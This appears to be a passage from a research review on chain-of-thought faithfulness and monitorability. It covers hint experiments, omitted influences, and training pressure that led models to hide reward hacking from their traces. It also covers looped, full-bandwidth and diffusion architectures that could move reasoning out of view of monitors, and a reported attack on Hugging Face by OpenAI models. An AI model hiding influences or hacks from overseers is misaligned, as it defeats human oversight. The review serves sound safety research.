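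Training favours sentences in the chain of thought that lead to good answers, because the answer may depend on them. But it doesn't directly train the model to show what led it to write those sentences. Asking for another sentence that explains the choice doesn't solve the problem, because an internal computation has to choose that sentence too.

In an invented example, a model reads a long file about two builders, Ashby and Brook, and has to recommend one. The file contains many true facts in favour of each. The model writes down nine facts and recommends whichever builder more of them favour. If each fact is equally likely to favour either builder, the model recommends Ashby half the time.

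Suppose the file also mentions that the client's cousin works for Ashby. The model never writes about the cousin, but each fact it picks now has a 60% chance of favouring Ashby, so it recommends Ashby 73% of the time. If it wrote 25 facts instead of nine, the figure would be 85%, so in this case longer reasoning makes the bias worse.

Every fact in the trace is true, and the model uses all of them. If five facts favour Ashby and four favour Brook, reversing any one of the five changes the recommendation. Neither a fact-checker nor an experimenter who edits the trace would find anything wrong. The bias is in which facts stayed in the file, and a reader can't detect it from a single trace, because an unbiased model would sometimes write the same nine facts.

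### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually study this by planting the influence themselves, so they know what the trace leaves out. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did so in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues describe the experiment, the right multiple-choice option in the prompt was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their explanations never mentioned it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

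The models also wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers, so the bias had changed the traces as well as the answers. The models may have settled on B first and then made up a justification, or the pattern may have influenced the reasoning, which then led to B.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known later experiment, described in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. The six kinds of hint included somebody's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and an answer from unauthorised access to a system. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

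*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) mentions two further results from that work. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, and a model that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young then repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young measured disclosure in two ways. In the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the looser one, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as disclosure. A panel of three models then judged the remaining traces.

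| Model | Stricter measure | Looser measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 23.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 18.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 12.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 10.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 9.8 |
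| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 7.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 6.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |

These rates are much higher than the earlier ones, but they depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 alone has scored 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%, and Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans that put it at 59%. Young suggests three reasons for the gap with the 39% result: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate is therefore very hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

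The gap between the two measures was widest for the hint about a professor's opinion. A phrase about the professor appeared in 97.3% of these traces, but the judge counted only 53.9% as presenting the opinion as a basis for the answer. A model can write that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out for itself, then arrive at B. That trace mentions the influence but is misleading about its role.

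Disclosure on the stricter measure ranged from 35.5%, when the hint claimed the model had chosen the same answer before, to 79.4%, when the answer came from unauthorised access. Model size hardly predicted the rates.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final responses separately for hint-related keywords, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the responses. GPT-OSS-120B never used them in its final responses. Young calls this systematic suppression. That seems too strong, since a final response to a multiple-choice question doesn't need to cover everything the model considered. But someone who reads only the final response will miss most of these influences.

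### What an omission shows

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation. They call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound reasoning, the conclusion depends on them, and they include everything relevant that caused the conclusion. The nine facts about the builders arguably meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because they leave out the cousin. Barez and colleagues don't require a full record of the model's internal computation, and they accept that a trace that affects the answer is better than one that doesn't. But they worry that people treat traces as explanations. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

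The blogger nostalgebraist thinks people have concluded far too much from this research. People who explain a decision never list every influence on it, and may not know them all, so it's unclear why we should expect a complete list from a language model. The blogger also objects to experiments that edit the trace. Such an experiment is like having a machine take over a woman's voice, make her say that people in Paris speak Italian, and give back control just as she has to name the language. If she says "French", the experimenter concludes that her reasoning didn't produce her answer. A trace can also be accurate without having produced the answer, since on an easy question both may state something the model worked out at once.

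This is a good reply to anyone who treats every omission as deception or thinks reading traces is a waste of time, but it helps less when the missing influence is the one the reader wants to know about. A rejected job applicant who asks whether her name counted against her learns nothing from hearing that all explanations are incomplete. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks the more practical question of whether traces contain enough for developers to monitor their models, and tentatively answers that they might.

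Zaman and Srivastava take a position between these, separating incompleteness from unfaithfulness. A computation that runs across a whole network must lose detail when the model puts it into a few sentences, but those sentences can still be accurate. In their tests of three small models, the usual hint test flagged at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. Replacing a flagged trace with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and up to 72% in one setting with larger models. They also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that, once forgotten, changed the answer the model gave without writing a trace.

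These results show that the model used at least some of the flagged traces, but not that the traces gave its reasons. If the model needed the facts listed in the trace about the builders to decide, that trace would pass the "..." test even though it doesn't mention the cousin.

They also argue that models disclose more when they have more chances. They sampled 128 traces per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and calculated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, that probability reached nearly 90% with 16 traces.

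The extra budget here pays for more traces, not longer ones. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A reader of a single trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The other two small models stayed below 50% even with more samples. Sampling more traces made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in the metadata or took the form of black squares beside the suggested options.

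Zaman and Srivastava think this contrast between hints is evidence against luck, since random disclosure should rise similarly for every hint with more tries. That argument is weak where disclosure is rare. A hint mentioned in one trace in a thousand would have only a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries, which would look flat on a graph. Their automatic judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. The results of the other tests held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces with no hint-related words.

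### How an unmentioned hint acts through the text

The mediation results above showed that part of the professor hint's effect passed through traces that didn't mention the hint. How much of the effect passes through the trace, rather than directly from prompt to answer, depends on the hint. When the metadata gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. With the black squares, which a model has to notice as a pattern, more of the effect went through the trace. In one larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the trace written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

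Macar and colleagues tried to locate the influence in the text. They found 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's supposed opinion made a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence, pasted each opening under the same question without the hint, and let the model finish each one 100 times.

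The model gave the hinted answer more often as the opening got longer. This increase was usually gradual and not caused by any single sentence. The model also didn't immediately reject the borrowed reasoning, even though nothing in its prompt now favoured that answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly shifts many choices about what to recall, how to present it, and when to reconsider.

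Some of the rise would happen without any hint, because the selected traces all end in a particular answer and the later part of any such trace tends to support that answer. Better evidence comes from the full set of traces, where the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. The model seems to have rechecked its reasoning less in those cases.

Macar and colleagues found something similar to the case of the builders in job applications. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The résumé stayed the same while the name at the top suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. Sentences in its reasoning that described the candidate as too senior for the role made rejection more likely. The work history was identical, so this description was equally true of every version of the candidate, but how often the model made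 points like this varied with the name. Comparing Black women with white men, the researchers estimate that differences in the kinds of sentence the model wrote could account for 77.5% of the name's effect on average. The estimate comes from a regression, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

Probes can detect some of this influence before the model writes the first word of its reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three small models to predict whether a hint would change the answer, using only traces that didn't mention the hint. Given one case where the hint would change the answer and one where it wouldn't, the probes ranked them correctly 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one test with Qwen-3-8B, a probe could also identify which option the hint favoured with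 99% accuracy at the start of the trace. Accuracy fell in the middle of the trace to near the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% by the end.

Mirtaheri and Belkin interpret this as the model committing to an answer early and then arguing for it, but the probes don't establish that. A model is easier to sway when it is unsure, so a probe could predict whether it will be swayed just by detecting uncertainty, even if the model hasn't yet settled on an answer.

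### When the model needs its trace

Many of the hint experiments used questions that models could answer without writing anything, so unmentioned influences might be a problem only when the trace justifies an answer the model already has. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, Qwen3-8B read a patient's record and chose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so it can't have settled on that diagnosis before it began to write.

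They measured each item's influence by deleting it from the record and sampling about a thousand new traces. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it. Then sex must have contributed to at least (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20% of the correct diagnoses. The actual averages were 19% for sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". A second model checked whether each trace used the item in its reasoning or only repeated it from the record. The traces almost never used either item in their reasoning.

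Bürger and colleagues then took traces written without the item and added it to the record only after the model had settled on an answer. This late addition produced about 7% of the item's total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So most of the item's influence depended on its being in the record while the model wrote the trace. The item changed a trace that the model needed, and the trace didn't show that influence.

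There's nothing sinister in this, since a patient's sex is relevant to thyroid disease and here it helped the model get the diagnosis right. The experiments used models of at most 31 billion parameters and don't show which individual diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. But they show that a trace can be necessary and still leave out an influence on its content. A model may need many steps to interpret the laboratory values but only a slight shift at each step to take account of sex.

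### Three failures

A trace can mislead someone about the reasons for an answer in at least three ways, which the builders can illustrate:

- **Leaving out an influence.** The model recommends Ashby and never mentions the cousin.
- **Stating a false reason.** The model writes that it chose Ashby on price, when the price made no difference.
- **Giving a true step for a hidden purpose.** The model cites Ashby's ten-year guarantee, which is real and affects the recommendation, but it picked that fact because it helped Ashby.

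Writing the reasoning before the answer helps least with omissions. The model doesn't need to mention the cousin if the cousin can affect each choice of fact within a forward pass or two. Leaving an influence out becomes harder when the influence itself takes long reasoning to work out. If the model could tell that the cousin works for Ashby only by piecing together a dozen invoices, it would probably have to write some of that down. Bürger and colleagues similarly expect, though they haven't tested it, that an influence will show up in the trace once the model has to devote enough consecutive forward passes to it, provided that training hasn't taught the model to hide it or made its reasoning illegible.

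False reasons are more vulnerable, depending on what is false. If the model uses a false statement about the world, such as a wrong price for the roof, it can get a wrong total. A false statement about its own motives usually causes no such error. The model can write "I am choosing Ashby on price" as the last line before the recommendation, and nothing after that line depends on whether it is true.

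Testing whether a step affects the answer rules out reasons that played no part in it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. The model invented arithmetic that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation found that those steps had little effect on the answer, which came from the hint. If changing the price in the builders' trace never changes the recommendation, the claim about price is false in the same way. If it does change the recommendation, price mattered, but the cousin may still have mattered more.

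Showing that the answer depends on a step does not rule out a hidden purpose, because the step serves that purpose only if it affects the answer. The mention of the guarantee, for example, helps Ashby only if it influences the recommendation. An edit test will correctly show that influence, which may make the trace look more trustworthy than it is. "Purpose" may also be too strong a word, since the model might be pursuing a goal or might just have a learned tendency to favour whatever its prompt seems to favour. Either could produce the same nine facts.

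Still, a model can steer this way only where it can predict a sentence's effect without writing out its plan. Mentioning a guarantee, for example, obviously favours the builder who offers it. But in a long investigation, a clue's importance may become clear only after twenty further steps, and a model that can't take those steps internally has no basis for choosing which clue to mention. It could work out in writing which clues would help, but then people could read its plan. So a hidden purpose is easier to serve through many small choices with obvious effects than through an intricate plan.

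Finding such a bias takes many traces. In the builders example, an experimenter could delete the line about the cousin and compare the traces. Reliably detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would take roughly 400 facts from each version of the file, or about 45 traces. But the experimenter must first suspect that the line about the cousin matters. A preference that the model acquired in training is even harder to find, because there is no line in the prompt to delete.

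## How training and model design change what must be written

Developers have a lot of control over what a model needs to write and what it gains by writing it. They choose what the reward covers, how much the model learns to do in one forward pass, and whether anything besides text passes from one token to the next. Any of these choices can make a working trace more like a report.

### Rewarding how the trace looks

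When training rewards only the answer, nobody's opinion of the trace affects the score. Suppose developers add a bonus b whenever a judge, who may be a person or another model, likes the trace. The average reward is then

J = P(correct answer) + b × P(judge approves).

This restores the first premise of the human-simulator argument, since training now pushes the text towards what a reader approves of.

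The bonus has more effect on steps that matter less to the answer. Suppose the judge prefers a false version of a step, perhaps because most people believe it. Writing the false version adds b to the reward but lowers the chance of a correct answer by e, so training favours it whenever b is larger than e. In the invented examples, e was 0.75 for a wrong product in the theatre question and 0.01 for a wrong proton count in the question about gold. With a bonus of 0.1, the model would soon write that gold has 78 protons if the judge wrongly believed it, but it would not write the wrong product to match a judge's belief, because it would lose too many correct answers.

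But e can change during training. If the model learns to do the multiplication in its forward passes, it can write the wrong product for the judge and still answer 357. A bonus for appearance therefore favors moving computation out of the text, which a reward for the answer alone does not.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives some figures on this for reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the traces. The share of cases in which the trace did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about hacking became 61% less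 frequent. In a comparable run without visible traces, the rate of mentioning hacks stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure on the traces caused the change.

The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. Such hacks also take little reasoning, so the model could probably leave them out of the trace without losing accuracy.

Small amounts of pressure on traces may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally graded traces while training several models and found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing. It still aims to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a by-product of training that rewards only checkable answers.

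Developers can also reward a trace without asking whether anybody likes it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for a trace C and an output A is

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If a model recommends each of two builders half the time, H(A) is 1 bit. If the trace lets a reader guess the recommendation correctly 90% of the time, whichever builder it favours, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the trace has supplied 0.53.

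They tested this training on three models whose traces had been made less useful by compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It improved monitorability in all three. In models with undamaged traces, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the trace more relevant to the answer.

This avoids the problem of a judge with false beliefs, but mutual information stays the same if the model swaps the words "safe" and "stolen" throughout. It also measures only how informative the trace is about the output. When the diamond behind the robber's screen makes no difference to the footage, a trace can be as informative as possible about the forecast without mentioning the diamond.

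### Doing more without writing

Even if nobody grades the trace, a more capable model may need less of it. In the box example, a model that could follow 16 links without writing, instead of 8, needed only 3 written results instead of 7. But if people then give this model chains of 128 links instead of 64, it needs 7 again. So hard tasks may continue to need long traces as models improve, while any particular inference becomes easier to leave out. For example, getting from "there is a screen in front of the camera" to "the diamond is probably gone" takes no more steps for a more capable model, which can follow more steps without writing.

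In a study of 10 November 2026, OpenAI researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-trace ability and controllability. Controllability is how well a model can control the properties of its trace in ways that make the trace less useful to a monitor.

They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining had more no-trace ability, and that some changes in architecture increased it too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

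perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens)).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. draganover also collects evidence for a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a reasoning trace, and asks all the leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

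One likely reason for the link is that people often write down results without the working. A travel diary might record that a train left at 4:50, took 95 minutes and arrived at 6:25. To predict "6:25", a model has to do the addition in its forward passes, because the diary doesn't show it. A model that gets better at predicting such text gets more practice at silent reasoning, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

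Reinforcement learning and model-generated data, by contrast, could increase controllability. In OpenAI's earlier tests, which first measured controllability by checking whether models could follow instructions about their traces, it was higher in larger models but lower after additional post-training and when models reasoned for longer. The researchers concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. Both results can be right, because the effect may depend on the kind of post-training, but the earlier one is no longer a good reason to expect that further training will generally make traces harder to control.

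The comparison between developers is also uneven. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its trace than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

OpenAI's researchers call the two quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-trace ability shows what a model can do without writing, but a model that could skip a step may still write it out. Controllability shows whether a model can change its trace when asked, which isn't evidence that it will do so unasked. A trace can also become less informative while both measures stay the same, for example if the model writes less. The researchers nevertheless conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

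That fits findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. In May 2026 it predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make the institute's test models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

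No-trace ability rises as models improve in general, so measuring it alone can't show whether a particular change made matters worse. Redwood Research (2026), in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, suggests comparing how much a new method raises no-trace ability with how much it raises overall ability. If no-trace ability rises far more than past progress would predict, the method is shifting work out of the text, not just producing a better model.

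### Running the same layers again

Architecture can increase no-trace ability more directly. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs a token's activations through the same block of layers more than once before producing the next token. Each pass uses the same parameters, so the model gets deeper without getting larger.

Suppose a 60-layer model runs its first 10 layers once, its middle 40 layers three times and its last 10 layers once. Each token then passes through 10 + 3 × 40 + 10 = 140 layers. The full set of activations, thousands of numbers, returns to the start of the loop without becoming text. A looped model still writes tokens and can write a trace. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, describes the final answer as such a model's only natural-language output, which could be true only of a model that writes no trace.

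The loop also passes nothing extra from one token to the next. If looping raises the longest silent computation from 60 layers to 140, it stays at 140 however many tokens the model writes. A 64-layer model without loops has the same depth as a 32-layer model that runs all its layers twice, and there is no obvious reason the looped one should be harder to monitor. It may be slightly easier, since reusing parameters limits what the second pass can do.

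### The argument over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its soon-to-be-released GPT-6 Astra, but was limiting the technique to keep the trace legible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that it was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on traces to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

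Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not confirm the loops. He agreed that monitoring traces was fragile and becoming harder, but attributed this to causes that don't depend on architecture.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, welcomed the disclosure but noticed that it was compatible with a "dial". OpenAI might have set the number of loops low while being able to turn it up easily. In the exchange that *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces, he asks for three further facts:

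- whether OpenAI could run the model at much greater depth and get better results, perhaps after a tiny amount of extra training
- whether the model's ability to reason silently had jumped above the trend
- whether the design would make it natural to increase depth massively in a later model

Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. The two camps had agreed a year earlier that developers should consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki and one of Greenblatt's colleagues at Redwood both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to do this.

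A factor of two may matter more than it sounds. The author of *How concerned should we be* cites an earlier result that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-trace time horizon, which is the length of task it can do without writing, measured by how long the task takes people. If that held generally, twice the layers would give a horizon about six times as long, since

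2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2.

The author has limited confidence in the 1.3 because the experiments had several confounders, and expects loops to help less than new layers would. But Geoffrey Irving has been asking specialists in circuit complexity about arguments from depth, and so far they have told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. The ratio alone is therefore not very reassuring.

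TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Greenblatt also observed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Loops, lower perplexity, or both could explain this. TNW adds that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

### Whether the dial turns

The evidence is mixed on whether looped models can benefit from large numbers of loops. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with 32 loops on average and could make use of 64 when running. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) goes much further with a model of only 7 million parameters. In looped models, later passes can overwrite correct intermediate results and even undo finished solutions, so this model has an added connection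 that learns what to keep from earlier passes. Without writing out any reasoning, it reached 97.9% accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps.

Larger language models have used far fewer loops. Ouro used four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, used two. In one set of experiments, ordinary looped transformers reportedly got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. These figures come from *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author had an AI model summarize the papers and had not read most of them. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that adding loops to a finished model by simply repeating some of its layers usually makes the model worse, but also proposes a more careful method.

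Sudoku probably suits this method better than most language tasks do, because it has fixed rules and a solution that a model can approach by repeated refinement. The author guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. According to the AI-written summary, a small number currently appears to be the efficient choice, which would make an enormous hidden increase in depth unlikely for now. But efficiency can change. If somebody finds a way to make a hundred loops efficient, the 60-layer example would go from 140 layers per token to 4,020.

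Pachocki's reply therefore answers the alarm about Astra's present depth fairly well, but leaves open how much that depth could increase. Disclosure could settle more of the disagreement. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify the figures. The outsiders could do this without seeing the designs, by interviewing staff and giving employees a way to report false statements. Companies could give each figure as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which anyone can calculate.

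### Passing more than a word to the next token

Some designs remove the limit on silent depth. In a standard transformer, only the sampled token goes back into the first layer, and the model discards its top-layer activations. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) instead uses a small learned gate at each step to mix the previous token's top-layer activations with the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) of the token just written. The mixture becomes the next input.

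A full-bandwidth transformer carries thousands of numbers from one token to the next, while a standard one carries at most about 17 bits. The full-bandwidth model still writes tokens, but its computation no longer has to go through them.

Dots, which add no serial depth in a standard transformer, can add it in a full-bandwidth one. If a full-bandwidth transformer can follow eight links of the box puzzle in one pass, it could in principle follow eight, write a dot, carry its place in the chain forward, and follow eight more. After eight passes it would have followed all 64 links, and its trace would be seven dots. The trace could equally well be a paragraph about something else.

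Researchers could still edit the trace and rerun the model, since it would recompute its activations from the edited text, but they would have to interpret the results differently. If a standard model fails when it has to answer at once, succeeds when it writes out its reasoning, and gets no benefit from writing dots instead, then it probably relies on the content of the text. A full-bandwidth model may not rely on the words even when a problem is far too long for one pass, because it may need only the additional passes.

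The experiments so far are small, using models with one billion parameters trained on up to 400 billion tokens. These models matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and wrote shorter traces with equal or better accuracy. The traces may be shorter because some of the reasoning moved into the activations, but a model that makes fewer mistakes would also write less. Shorter traces matter for monitoring whatever the cause, since *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. However, the shortening reportedly disappeared after the models learned to follow instructions.

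Developers have probably avoided such designs more because of the extra computation needed to train them than out of caution. A standard transformer can train on every token of a document at once, because processing one token doesn't require the top layer's output for the previous token. Feeding that output back in makes this parallel training impossible, so the researchers introduced feedback only late in pretraining and approximated it with several passes over the text. One of them acknowledged that they had no conclusive results on how best to use the additional computation.

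*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design that carries a hidden state through every token of the prompt and the response. Each new token extends the silent path by the full depth of the network's decoder. With a 30-layer decoder, the path is 3,000 layers long after 100 tokens. Zhang says the design has not yet been shown to improve reasoning or efficiency.

### Drafting many tokens at once

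Diffusion language models change the order in which text appears. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from an ordinary Gemma 4 model, starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises the whole canvas repeatedly. In each round it keeps the tokens it is fairly sure of and replaces many of the others. Every position can affect every other position:

draft of trace and answer → revised draft of trace and answer → … → final text

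If a short trace and its answer share a canvas, the model can settle on the answer before it writes the working. In the theatre problem, it could settle on 357 in the third round and fill in "23 × 18 = 414" in the ninth, choosing a product that fits the answer. A reader would still see the working above the answer, but it would be an after-the-fact report.

Longer outputs are still written partly in order. Each canvas holds 256 tokens, and when the model finishes one, it adds it to the prompt and starts another. The finished canvas no longer changes, so a long trace can still causally precede an answer several canvases later.

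Between rounds, the model passes on the draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of the candidate tokens, weighted by probability. If "safe" has a probability of 60% and "stolen" 40%, the vector combines their embeddings in that proportion, while the draft shows only one of the words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on opaque serial depth, the longest computation between readable points, with and without counting these intermediate states as readable.

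| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 rounds. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the ratio to about nine. Even so, nearly everything depends on whether people can read the intermediate states.

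Engels and colleagues tested this by restricting what the blended vectors could contain. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability of at least 3%. They then ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared the surviving tokens with the final text. With the 3% cutoff, most of the surviving tokens matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were close to it in meaning. The vectors mostly held predictions of the final text, and the model did not seem to be using them for a separate line of reasoning. Many of the eight most likely tokens were uninterpretable, but largely because the model often gave almost all the probability to the first token, and the other seven were arbitrary.

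This is good evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model. DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of how much a monitor could learn from the text. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on details of the model's design and training, including the step that pulls the vectors towards the embeddings of real words. They think a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the intermediate states much more opaque.

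Readable states also don't make the process readable. With eight candidates at each of 256 positions over 16 rounds, a single canvas produces 32,768 guesses, and any of them may have influenced any guess in the next round. Engels and colleagues found cases where the model reasoned out of chronological order. An owner would have to work out from the drafts whether the predictor's notes about the screen led to its forecast or the forecast led to the notes.
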